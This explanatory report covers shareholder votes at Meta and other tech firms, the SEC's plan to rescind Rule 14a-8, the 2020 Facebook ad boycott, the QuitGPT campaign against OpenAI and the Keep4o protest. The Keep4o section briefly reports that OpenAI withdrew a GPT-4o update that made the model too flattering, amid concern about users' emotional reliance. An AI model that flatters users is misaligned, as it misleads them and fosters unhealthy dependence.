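Founders of technology firms often hold shares with extra votes, which makes the published results misleading. Suppose insiders cast a share s of all the votes and oppose a proposal, and the published support is r. Support among everyone else is then

r ÷ (1 − s).

If insiders cast 60 per cent of the votes, all against a proposal, and the company reports 20 per cent support, then half of the remaining 40 per cent of votes were in favour (20 ÷ 40).

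In April 2026, Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13.5 per cent of Meta's shares but had 60.8 per cent of the voting power. This was because he held nearly all of the company's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, while ordinary Class A shares carry one.

At Meta's meeting on 27 May 2026, shareholders voted on a request for a report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI. The request received 503.7 million votes in favour and 4,446.9 million against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). That is 10.2 per cent in favour. Zuckerberg controlled 3,418.9 million votes. Subtracting them from the votes against leaves about 1,028 million and raises support to 32.9 per cent. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter analysis, made the same calculation for the whole ballot.

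| Request to Meta, May 2026 | Published support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes for every share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results separately for each class of share | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

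Zuckerberg cast about 69 per cent of the votes on the AI data request, more than his 60.8 per cent share of the total voting power, because many other shareholders didn't vote. Using the lower figure to calculate outside support would understate it, at 26 per cent.

The calculation assumes that Zuckerberg voted against every proposal, which the published totals make almost certain. Nearly all the Class B shares were represented at the meeting, and every shareholder proposal received fewer than 1.4 billion votes, far fewer than Zuckerberg controlled. He could have split his votes, but he had no obvious reason to.

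Without the adjustment, the first two requests in the table look like failures, although outside investors clearly supported them. The adjustment raises support for the child safety request much less. Proxy Impact's *Shareholders Move to Link Meta Executive Pay to Child Safety* (2026) set out the sponsors' case the day before the vote. Two months earlier, a New Mexico court had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta after finding that it had misled people about safety and concealed what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. Thirteen investors had joined the sponsor in filing the request. But about nine in ten outside votes went against it, so Zuckerberg's control doesn't explain the defeat. Investors may have worried about the risk but disliked using executive pay to address it.

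Insiders' votes also count towards the support a proposal needs before it can be filed again. Meta's shareholders had voted on the AI data request once before, when it won 9.93 per cent, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. After two votes a proposal needs 15 per cent, so Meta could refuse this one in 2027 even though about a third of outside votes supported it.

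Outside shareholders can't remove directors at Meta either. John Elkann, a director who had attended fewer meetings than most of his colleagues, won re-election with 82.7 per cent of the vote. Without Zuckerberg's votes he would have had 44.6 per cent.

Meta's board says that the share structure lets managers focus on the long term and that independent directors protect other shareholders. But a founder with secure control can ignore investors worried about safety as easily as those who want quick profits.

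In May 2026 most votes from Meta's outside shareholders were for equal voting rights. Five months later the company created a class of shares with no votes. A committee of independent directors had recommended the plan. Companies through which Zuckerberg holds his shares had 56.1 per cent of the voting power and approved the change in writing, so Meta didn't need to hold a meeting (*Information Statement*, 2026). From January 2027 Meta can use the new shares to raise money, pay staff and buy companies without reducing anyone's share of the votes. Zuckerberg will also be able to sell some of his stake, under agreed conditions, and keep his voting power.

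Alphabet has a similar structure. At its June 2026 meeting, a proposal for one vote per share won 31 per cent of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that it would have won 96 per cent without the Class B shares.

### Three campaigns

#### The gender pay gap

Arjuna Capital, a small investment firm, asked eBay in 2015 to report on the difference in pay between its male and female staff. The request won about 8 per cent of the vote. Arjuna filed it again, and in April 2016 it won about 51 per cent against the board's advice. eBay later published pay figures.

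Such a large change in one year is unusual. Between eBay's first and second votes, Arjuna made the same request to other technology firms, and Intel, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft all agreed to publish figures. That made it harder for eBay to argue that a report was unnecessary or impractical. Amazon had first tried to exclude the proposal, but SEC staff refused to support the exclusion. In March 2016 Amazon announced that women earned 99.9 cents for every dollar that men earned in equivalent jobs.

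Comparing pay in equivalent jobs shows whether a company pays women less for the same work, but not whether men hold most of the highest-paid jobs. Arjuna therefore began asking companies for the median gap, which compares the middle-earning woman with the middle-earning man. The bank Citigroup reported that its women earned 99 per cent as much as men in comparable jobs, but their median pay, which it published in 2019, was 71 per cent of men's.

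The campaign was very effective at getting companies to publish figures. Its effect on pay is less clear, because a company that already paid equally within each grade could meet the original request without giving anyone a rise.

#### Apple's civil rights audit

In March 2022 Apple's shareholders voted on a request for an independent audit of how the company's policies and products affected civil rights. The Service Employees International Union was among the sponsors. Apple opposed the request, saying its existing work covered the subject, but about 54 per cent of votes were in favour. Apple then commissioned an outside law firm to carry out an assessment.

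At about the same time, Amazon's shareholders were voting on a comparable request, the proposed study of Rekognition, which never won a majority. Apple has one class of share and no controlling founder, so its board faced a majority that could also vote directors out. Civil rights audits were also becoming familiar, since Airbnb and Facebook had already published theirs and interest had grown after the murder of George Floyd.

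The Apple vote is the clearest example here of a board reversing its position after losing. But Apple still chose the auditor, and an audit doesn't commit a company to act on its findings.

#### The AFL-CIO on AI and workers

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, began filing proposals on AI for the 2024 meetings. It asked companies to report how they used AI and to publish any ethical guidelines they had adopted. The federation was worried about automated hiring decisions, job losses and the use of writers' and actors' work, which had been an issue in the Hollywood strikes of 2023. Apple and Disney tried to exclude the proposal as ordinary business, but SEC staff refused to support them.

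The request won 37.5 per cent of the vote at Apple in February 2024 and about 43 per cent at Netflix in June, both very high for a new subject. Apple published principles for responsible AI that June, but as part of a product launch, so the vote may have had little to do with them.

### Votes on AI in 2025 and 2026

Later proposals on AI have won much less support. In 2025 a request that Alphabet report on political and religious bias in its generative AI won 0.46 per cent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI at Google Inc*. Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc* lists requests on the company's 2026 ballot about the board's oversight of AI, AI-generated misinformation and the use of data for AI. All of them failed. Walmart (2026) announced that a request for a report on how AI and automation affect its workplaces won 4.95 per cent.

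Part of the apparent fall comes from the choice of companies. Neither Apple nor Netflix has a controlling shareholder. Meta does, but support among its outside shareholders was 32.9 per cent, not far below the result at Apple. Walmart's founding family owns nearly half the shares, so if the family voted against the request, still only about 10 per cent of the other votes supported it. Investors seem more willing to ask a technology firm about its data than to ask a retailer about jobs, although three or four votes can't establish a pattern.

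Conservative sponsors now file many of these proposals. One of them, the National Legal and Policy Center, filed the AI data proposal at Meta, according to Boardroom Alpha. The proposal concerned the risks that improper use of outside data posed to the company and the public, which investors with quite different politics could also worry about. A proposal about discrimination against Americans in Meta's use of H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, won only 0.23 per cent of the vote, or 0.76 per cent without Zuckerberg's votes.

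Across all companies, proposals opposing environmental and social policies made up about a fifth of those voted on in 2026, and none passed, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season*. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026) found that support for conservative groups' proposals was often below 10 per cent, but that no environmental or social proposal from any side passed at the roughly 3,000 large American companies it covers. The most successful social requests, on political spending and lobbying, won between 40 and 50 per cent support.

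### Do proposals change what companies do?

The most careful evidence concerns governance proposals, such as requests to make directors stand for election every year. Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe compared proposals that barely passed with proposals that barely failed. The companies in the two groups should be much alike, so any difference afterwards probably comes from the vote. McRitchie (2026) reports in *Lobby Day* that passing raised a company's share price by about 1.3 per cent, and that each change the company then adopted was worth about 2.8 per cent. The first figure is smaller partly because boards don't adopt every proposal that passes.

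Findings about governance proposals may not carry over to facial recognition or AI, because governance changes mainly benefit shareholders. Grewal, Serafeim and Yoon (2016), in *Shareholder Activism on Sustainability Issues*, studied 2,665 proposals, including many on environmental and social questions. They found that a company's performance on an issue tended to improve after shareholders filed a proposal about it, even though the proposals almost never won a majority. But sponsors may choose companies that are already under pressure to improve, and performance ratings can rise when a company adopts a policy or publishes a report, whether or not anything else changes.

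In *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance*, David, Bloom and Hillman (2007) found nearly the opposite in data from the 1990s. They reported that companies facing shareholder proposals later did worse on social measures, and suggested that managers had resisted the activists with money and effort that could have gone into better conduct.

Shareholder pressure is most likely to lead to disclosure. In *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks*, Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan (2021) found that companies revealed more about their climate risks after environmental proposals, especially when institutional investors had filed them. Similarly, in the pay-gap campaign, companies readily published figures, but real changes in pay were much harder to see. King's boycott research has a similar limit because it counted promises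 rather than changes in conduct.

### The 2026 season

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked SEC staff for a "no-action letter", in which the staff agreed not to recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. The letters were not binding, but both sides usually treated them as final. On 17 November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop giving their views on most requests, citing a backlog from that autumn's government shutdown and the amount of guidance already available. Companies still had to notify the SEC and the proposal's sponsor.

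Companies could now get a letter of no objection by telling the staff that they had a basis for exclusion. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) compares this process to a rubber stamp. Companies didn't use this freedom aggressively, and the share of proposals that reached a vote rose slightly, from 60 per cent in 2025 to 63.5 per cent. Some companies probably thought that holding a vote on a proposal likely to lose was less trouble than a lawsuit.

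Sponsors brought six lawsuits over companies' exclusion of their proposals from the ballot. Three were settled, two were decided largely in the companies' favor and one in the sponsor's. New York pension funds sued AT&T for excluding a proposal that requested data on workforce diversity, and AT&T soon agreed to put it on the ballot. Pension funds and large charities can afford to sue, but a private investor with $2,000 of shares usually can't. The SEC will follow the same approach in 2027.

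Estimates of how many proposals shareholders filed in 2026 differ widely. *The 2026 Proxy Season* reports a fall from 951 to about 789, or 17 per cent. A&O Shearman counts 627, a fall of 19 per cent. The totals differ, probably because the two counts cover different companies and dates, but the rates of decline are close. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* cites estimates of a 40 to 50 per cent fall without naming their source.

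The larger estimates of the fall in filings are hard to reconcile with the number of votes. A&O Shearman's figures imply that shareholders filed about 774 proposals in 2025 and voted on some 464 of them, compared with 398 votes in 2026. If filings had halved, shareholders would have filed only 387 proposals in 2026, fewer than they voted on. If filings had fallen by 40 per cent, about 86 per cent of them would have had to reach a vote, far above the actual share. A fall of a little under a fifth is much more plausible.

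Social proposals fell by about a third, from 209 to 141, and environmental proposals fell by about as much, while governance proposals rose by about 21 per cent. Sponsors may have moved to subjects that companies find harder to exclude. About 7 per cent of the proposals voted on won a majority, down from 14 per cent in 2025.

### The proposal to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC published a proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*. If the SEC adopts it, state law and each company's governing documents will determine whether the company must put shareholders' proposals on its ballot. Public comments closed on 20 November. According to McRitchie, the SEC had not held its final vote by 1 December, so the rule remained in force.

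The SEC's main argument is legal. It argues that Congress gave it power over how companies solicit proxies, and that the rule goes beyond this into company law, which belongs to the states. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said in the SEC's announcement (2026) that keeping out of state company law was one of his highest priorities. In its summary, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC gives policy reasons too, including its claim that a federal rule has kept states and companies from developing their own arrangements. It also objects to the cost and growing number of proposals, and cites the small share that win a majority as evidence that sponsors often pursue interests other owners don't share.

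In 1947, a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's authority to issue the rule, which complicates the argument that it is unlawful. A&O Shearman notes that if the rule is unlawful now, it was presumably unlawful for many of the decades in which the SEC enforced it. Courts may still agree with the SEC, depending on how much discretion they think Congress gave it.

The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie, who is campaigning to keep the rule, objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. At $49,000 each, the ten proposals on Meta's 2026 ballot would have cost the company about $490,000, a trivial sum for a business with revenue of $201 billion. A small company that receives several proposals would notice the expense more. Companies also pay this for proposals that almost nobody supports, including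 those that campaigners on the other side dislike.

Low support for proposals is weaker evidence than the SEC suggests. At companies such as Meta and Alphabet, the results include founders' votes. Companies also have the most reason to settle proposals they expect to pass, and the voting results leave out proposals that sponsors withdraw. The rule's defenders point to changes that only a minority of shareholders supported at first but that later became normal. As You Sow (2026), a group that files proposals for investors, credits the rule with helping to spread independent board leadership and wider disclosure. But that defence is strongest for governance, and the SEC is right that most proposals on social questions lose heavily.

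Some investors have asked for a smaller change. The *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggested limiting the SEC staff's rulings to contested exclusions or important policy questions. Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* that commenters have warned that companies may face more shareholder lawsuits if the rule is eliminated.

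BCLP's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) describes adoption of the proposal as likely, because Republican presidents appointed all the current commissioners. Opponents would probably sue, and a court could suspend the change while it heard the case. McRitchie thinks a final vote could come before the 2027 meetings, but A&O Shearman doubts that the change would affect those meetings.

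Without the rule, a sponsor could still write to other shareholders to ask for their votes, but would have to pay for it and follow each company's notice requirements. A related amendment would let managers cast a shareholder's votes as they chose on proposals missing from the company's proxy card, unless the shareholder had ticked a box to forbid it. Since many people don't tick such boxes, managers would gain votes against proposals that those shareholders had never seen.

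States could also compete for companies by making proposals harder to file, which investors described to Webb and Gambetta (2026) as a "race to bottom" (*SEC shareholder proposal changes*). A 2025 Texas law already lets listed companies based there adopt a much higher ownership requirement of $1 million or 3 per cent of the voting shares. A union or a large pension fund might meet it, but most of the small investors who file proposals could not.

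## Pressure from users and advertisers

Users and advertisers can stop paying a technology firm at once, without owning its shares or waiting for its annual meeting. How much this hurts depends on how many customers the firm has and how much each one pays. Suppose the customers who join a boycott normally provide a share s of the firm's revenue, cut their spending by a fraction c and stay away for a fraction t of the year. If nobody takes their place, the firm loses

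s × c × t

of its annual revenue. A software supplier that gets 20 per cent of its revenue from one bank loses 5 per cent of a year's revenue if the bank leaves for three months (0.2 × 1 × 0.25). A service with ten million subscribers who all pay the same would have to lose two million of them for three months to suffer as much.

Customers' leverage also depends on whether they have an alternative. A shop that finds most of its buyers through one advertising platform loses sales if it leaves, so it will probably return. A chatbot user can switch to a rival in minutes and may stay permanently if the rival's product is comparable. Users who pay nothing have the least influence on revenue, and a chatbot company saves the cost of answering them when they leave.

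### Stop Hate for Profit

On 17 June 2020 a coalition of civil rights and internet groups, including the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), the NAACP and Color of Change, asked businesses to stop advertising on Facebook and Instagram for all of July. These groups had already tried to change the policies of Facebook (now Meta) by talking to the company, according to *The Facebook ad boycott ended months ago* (Abril, 2020).

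Stop Hate for Profit's *Facebook Product Recommendations* sets out ten demands. The coalition wanted a civil rights expert among Facebook's top executives, regular independent audits of hate and misinformation, and refunds for companies whose advertisements had appeared beside material that Facebook later removed. It asked Facebook to take down groups devoted to white supremacy, antisemitism, violent conspiracies and several other causes, to stop recommending hateful groups, and to end its exemption for politicians. It also wanted Facebook to let people facing severe harassment reach a live employee.

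On Friday 26 June the consumer goods company Unilever joined the boycott. *Mark Zuckerberg sheds $7 billion as Facebook shares plunge* (Datoo, 2020) reported that Facebook's shares fell 8.3 per cent that day, taking $56 billion off the company's value. The fall was many times the average in King's boycott study, although King's figure allows for movements in the wider market and Facebook's does not. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would add a link to voting information to every post about voting, and would ban advertisements that described another demographic group as dangerous, even when politicians placed them.

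The organisers met Zuckerberg on 7 July but won no further concessions. Rashad Robinson of Color of Change told KQED that Facebook's executives came "expecting an 'A' for attendance". Zuckerberg had reportedly told his staff that the advertisers would return "soon enough".

### Nine million advertisers

Zuckerberg was largely right. More than 1,000 advertisers publicly joined the boycott, but Facebook had over 9 million, according to Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020). The 100 largest provided about 16 per cent of its $18.7 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2020. If all 100 had left for a month, Facebook would have lost about $1 billion, or 5 per cent of a quarter's revenue.

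Most large advertisers stayed on Facebook. The NZ Herald published estimates by Pathmatics, a firm that tracks advertising, for the 100 companies that had spent the most on Facebook in the first half of the year. Nine of them formally announced that they were pulling back, and cut their spending from $26.2 million to about $0.5 million. Together, the 100 companies spent $221.4 million between 1 and 29 July, $30 million less than the top 100 had spent a year earlier. The $30 million fall was about 0.5 per cent of Facebook's average monthly revenue. Pathmatics evidently tracks only part of the spending, because Facebook's own figures imply that its top 100 advertisers paid about $1 billion a month. But even a fall four times as large would have been only 2 per cent of monthly revenue.

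Facebook's advertising revenue in the first three weeks of July was 10 per cent higher than a year earlier, nearly the same growth as in the previous quarter. Its total revenue for the third quarter rose 22 per cent to $21.5 billion.

Facebook's millions of small advertisers explain most of this. They supplied the other 84 per cent of its revenue, spending an average of less than $600 a month each. The organisers would have had to recruit about 1.7 million average small advertisers to match the loss of the 100 largest. Facebook also auctions its advertising space, so a small business can take a slot that a famous brand gives up, perhaps at a lower price. The pandemic had just pushed many of these businesses to sell online, so they were more eager to buy ads.

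DEG, an advertising agency in Kansas, told the NZ Herald that 60 per cent of its clients joined the Facebook boycott in July, but that four-fifths of those planned to return in August. Many had decided that staying away was too difficult in a bad economy.

Some large companies stayed off Facebook for longer. In November, Verizon, Clorox, Coca-Cola, HP and Lego were in their fifth month without advertising there. Microsoft's spending fell from an average of $5.1 million a month in the second quarter to almost nothing in the third. Lego was still buying advertisements on Instagram, however, which Facebook owned, so Facebook continued to receive some of its money.

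The advertisers also had their own interests. Companies such as Walmart and Samsung cut their spending without joining the protest, and the pandemic was already shrinking marketing budgets, so nobody can say how much of the fall in spending was due to the protest. According to Digiday, many participants barely mentioned the coalition's demands. Heineken resumed advertising in August because it liked a four-point plan that Facebook had agreed with an advertising industry group. Advertisers mainly want their brands kept away from offensive posts, and Facebook could offer that without the reorganisation the civil rights groups had asked for.

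### What Facebook changed

A year after the launch, Stop Hate for Profit (2021) compared its demands with what Facebook had done and gave the company the lowest of four ratings. Facebook had hired a civil rights lawyer, Roy Austin, as a vice-president, but he did not report to its senior staff. In October 2020 it banned posts denying the Holocaust, yet the ADL found three months later that Facebook had left up every explicit example the group reported. Facebook stopped recommending civic and political groups to users, and in June 2021 it said it would end the special treatment of politicians' posts, but harassed users still couldn't reach an employee.

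The NAACP said that the civil rights position came directly from the campaign's demands, and the timing makes that believable. It also credited the campaign with the release of a long-delayed civil rights audit. The later changes owe at least as much to the disputed presidential election and the attack on the US Capitol, which both happened between the boycott and the spring of 2021.

The coalition thought some of its biggest gains came at companies it had not targeted, because they hoped to avoid being next. Reddit, which earned a better rating than Facebook, adopted its first site-wide policy against hate in June 2020. The boycott began that month, but people were also protesting George Floyd's murder, so Reddit may have been reacting to the protests.

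Facebook's value fell by $56 billion, far more than any revenue it lost to the boycott. Investors may have feared that many more advertisers would follow Unilever. Zuckerberg could wait for the sales figures to show that this had not happened, and he had enough votes to ignore impatient shareholders.

### QuitGPT

OpenAI is more exposed in one respect, because it sells subscriptions to individuals who can easily switch. In early February 2026 a group calling itself a collective of democracy activists launched QuitGPT, a campaign asking people to delete the ChatGPT app, cancel paid subscriptions and tell others. The group objected to donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who had each given $12.5 million to support Donald Trump, according to the Swiss broadcaster SRF's *Boykott gegen ChatGPT*. It also objected that the US immigration enforcement agency used a tool built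 on GPT-4 to recruit officers.

In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower support group Psst.org, the organisers said one of their first Instagram posts got 20 million views. They cited the historian Rutger Bregman's view that the best consumer boycotts are narrow and easy.

QuitGPT's campaign reached a much bigger audience after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. On 27 February, Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down because the company refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI had agreed to supply models for classified military networks. Farrant reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* that QuitGPT accused OpenAI of putting profit before public safety and recommended replacements including Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. According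 to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), the organisers were claiming 2.5 million participants by the following week, while ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users.

| Date in 2026 | Organisers' count | What they counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | Registrations on the campaign's website | SRF |
| February | 700,000 | People who had expressed support | SRF |
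| Around 1 March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, social media posts and sign-ups | Farrant |
| First week of March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges and social media posts | FOX 4 |
| Later | 4.5 million | People who joined through social media or the petition | *Raving Against the Machine* |

The table mostly measures attention. The March totals include people who shared a post but never had a ChatGPT account, as well as people who cancelled a subscription. In March the campaign's website put paid cancellations at 1.5 million, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. In the later interview, the organisers estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000. Even so, Psst.org's introduction to the interview credited QuitGPT with getting over four million people to cancel.

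A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month in the United States, so 200,000 cancellations would cost OpenAI $48 million a year. The organisers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, about 31 times that sum. This is presumably their own calculation rather than a fall that any market recorded, because OpenAI was still only considering a stock market listing in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described the campaign.

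### What the app data show

Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use, found that users reacted suddenly to the Pentagon contract. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. From then until 3 March, daily removals averaged about three times their level over the previous 30 days. QuitGPT's organisers put the increase at almost 600 per cent, about twice the peak increase that Lee reports.

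Even when app removals triple, the number of people leaving can be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 1,000 normally removes the app each day. If removals triple for four days, 12 users in 1,000 leave instead of 4, so the company loses an extra 0.8 per cent of its users to the protest.

ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and another 5 per cent on the Sunday, but were still only 2 per cent below the previous week. Visits to its website from the United States were down 17 per cent on the same comparison. Lee gives the comparison date as 23 February, a Monday, so part of both falls may be an ordinary weekend dip. Worldwide, daily use of the app rose 3 per cent on Monday 2 March.

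Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store on 28 February, and on 2 March Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) noted that ChatGPT was right behind it. App Store rankings reflect new downloads, and ChatGPT, already on many phones, still had a mobile audience 60 times as large as Claude's.

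Most of Claude's climb also came before the contract. Sensor Tower ranked it 124th on 28 January, and it rose just over 20 places in the last week of February, so it was already in the low twenties by 22 February. The contract can explain only that last rise, though the last few places are presumably the hardest to gain.

People had other reasons to leave ChatGPT that month, including new advertisements and complaints about the quality of its latest model. Those can't easily explain why removals jumped fourfold in a single day, so the contract almost certainly caused the spike. Lee's figures end on 3 March, so they don't show how many people came back.

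### The amended contract

OpenAI published extracts from its Pentagon contract on 28 February and changes to it on 2 March, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The original contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". It barred unconstrained monitoring of Americans' "private information", but the Pentagon could have argued that this did not cover the location records, browsing histories and financial data that the government can buy from brokers, because data on sale to anyone was not private.

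Sam Altman asked the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told staff on 2 March that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement, and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new wording bars intentional use of OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including the use of commercially acquired personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The two sides had agreed to the wording but not signed it when Axios reported the change.

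The changes did not alter the weapons clause, which bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where the law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the surveillance language a significant improvement but said it "does not address autonomous weapons concerns".

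The surveillance clause has weak points too. It forbids "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, but American agencies that intercept foreigners' messages routinely collect Americans' messages along with them, without calling this intentional. It presents the ban on using bought data as something "the Department understands" rather than stating it directly. It doesn't protect non-Americans outside the United States. OpenAI published only extracts of the contract, so outsiders can't check whether another clause weakens the published ones. Some OpenAI staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to them.

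OpenAI defended its agreement with the Pentagon, arguing that the US military needs strong AI because adversaries are adopting it, and that the agreement contained more safeguards than any earlier one for classified use. OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, which it said ruled out fully autonomous weapons, and its engineers with security clearances would stay involved. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and opposed the government's labelling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

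### Who moved OpenAI

Only three days passed between the agreement and the new wording, so several kinds of pressure came at almost the same time. QuitGPT's demonstration outside OpenAI's headquarters can't have contributed to the changes, because it took place on 3 March, after Altman had announced them.

Before OpenAI signed its deal, employees circulated an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing the uses that Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 people had signed by 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that when the count passed 450, almost 400 of the signatures came from Google. So only a few dozen OpenAI employees had signed at that point, and the letter did not stop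 the company's deal.

Criticism of the finished contract seems to have had more effect. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI research scientist, wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal was worth it. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said in remarks quoted by TechRadar that it had become clear over the weekend that the original language "left legitimate questions unanswered" about new forms of legal surveillance. Altman also gave his explanation to employees before sharing it with the public. Fortune (2026) reported that by 10 March the open letter had nearly 900 signatures, employees of rival companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, had left over the affair.

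Anthropic's refusal made both kinds of protest easier. Its negotiators had reportedly sought guarantees about purchased data, a gap that OpenAI later closed, so critics could compare the terms Anthropic had refused with those OpenAI had signed. Users who were angry with OpenAI had an obvious alternative, and they could see switching to it as a way to reward good conduct. Journalists and legal experts then explained the loophole to people who would never have read the contract.

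The Decoder attributes the change to staff criticism and users leaving for Claude. That probably explains its speed, since the app removals gave OpenAI a reason to act over a weekend. The content of the change seems to owe more to the legal critics and the staff, who had objected to particular words, since most people who delete an app express only general disapproval.

Google's classified agreement two months later is a rough comparison. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2026) that the letter against it gathered about 1,000 signatures, yet Google went ahead. Staff protest without a visible loss of customers was apparently not enough to stop the agreement, though by then several rivals had agreed to similar work.

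The concession also required little of either side. The Pentagon said it had no intention of spying on Americans, so it could accept a clause against doing so, and OpenAI kept the contract. If OpenAI had insisted on a firm limit on autonomous weapons, it might have lost the deal, as Anthropic had.

QuitGPT's organisers said they would end the boycott only when OpenAI's executives committed to stop giving money to Trump and to technology companies' political funds, and when the company refused to let anyone use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They also want proof that OpenAI has complied. The demand about donations would be awkward for OpenAI to meet even if it wanted to, because Brockman and his wife donated personally.

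One offshoot targets an institutional customer. A campaigner at the University of Edinburgh has collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel its OpenAI contract, which the organisers value at over $1 million a year. At that value, persuading this one institution would cost OpenAI as much as persuading more than 4,000 individuals to cancel $20-a-month subscriptions.

### Keep4o

Six months before the Pentagon contract, a different group of ChatGPT users had pressed OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, an older model that many of them regarded as a companion. They won a concession within days.

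OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update that made the model too flattering. On 7 August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. OpenAI gave both product and safety reasons for the change. It presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model and later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements over GPT-4o.

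Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both, and 59 per cent contained none of the ten themes.

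Lai also searched the posts for language about losing a choice and about users' rights. Posts that described the change as forced on users more often made demands about rights. Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. That may be so, but a user who is already thinking about rights will naturally write about choice too, and the study can't separate cause from effect. The posts came from only 381 accounts, which averaged almost four posts each, so they show what committed protesters felt but reveal little about ChatGPT's other users.

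The dispute continued after GPT-4o came back. In September OpenAI confirmed that it sometimes switched people to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model they had chosen. Despite further protest, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers this longer period with 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu categorized the posts by subject, by users' reasons for keeping the model and by what users asked for. There were too many to read by hand, so Wu used GPT-4o mini, a related OpenAI model, to apply the categories. Besides access to GPT-4o, users wanted a say in how OpenAI changes and retires models, and many disputed that the newer models were adequate replacements. Like Lai, Wu selected posts by the campaign's hashtag, which largely leaves out people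 who welcomed the change or didn't notice it.

OpenAI could easily grant the demand in August 2025 because it still had the model and could restore it without giving up GPT-5. The users also wanted to keep using the company's product, so satisfying them protected its revenue. By February they had had six months to get used to the replacement, and OpenAI had given notice, which probably lowered the disruption cost, although neither study tests this explanation.

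Keep4o suggests that user pressure doesn't always make products safer. The people most attached to a model may be the ones its maker has most reason to worry about, and they have the strongest motive to protest. Their complaints still deserve an answer, because some had built their work around GPT-4o and OpenAI removed it in August without warning. Wu points out that software companies commonly mark a feature for removal, tell users what to use instead, and remove it only later. OpenAI could have done the same without giving up its safety aims, unless it thought the danger too urgent to wait.

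### Withholding data

People who use a service without paying still provide it with data, and some researchers have asked whether users could put pressure on companies by withholding it. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated this with a recommender system, which predicts what each person will like from what everyone has liked before. They removed the ratings of groups of different sizes from a set of real film ratings and measured how much worse the predictions became. They concluded that data strikes could be effective and could strengthen an ordinary boycott.

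The main obstacle is that each extra piece of data usually adds less than the one before. Suppose a system improves by the same amount every time its data doubles. If a tenth of users withdraw their data, the company loses only about 15 per cent of the gain from one doubling. Half would have to withdraw for it to lose the full gain.

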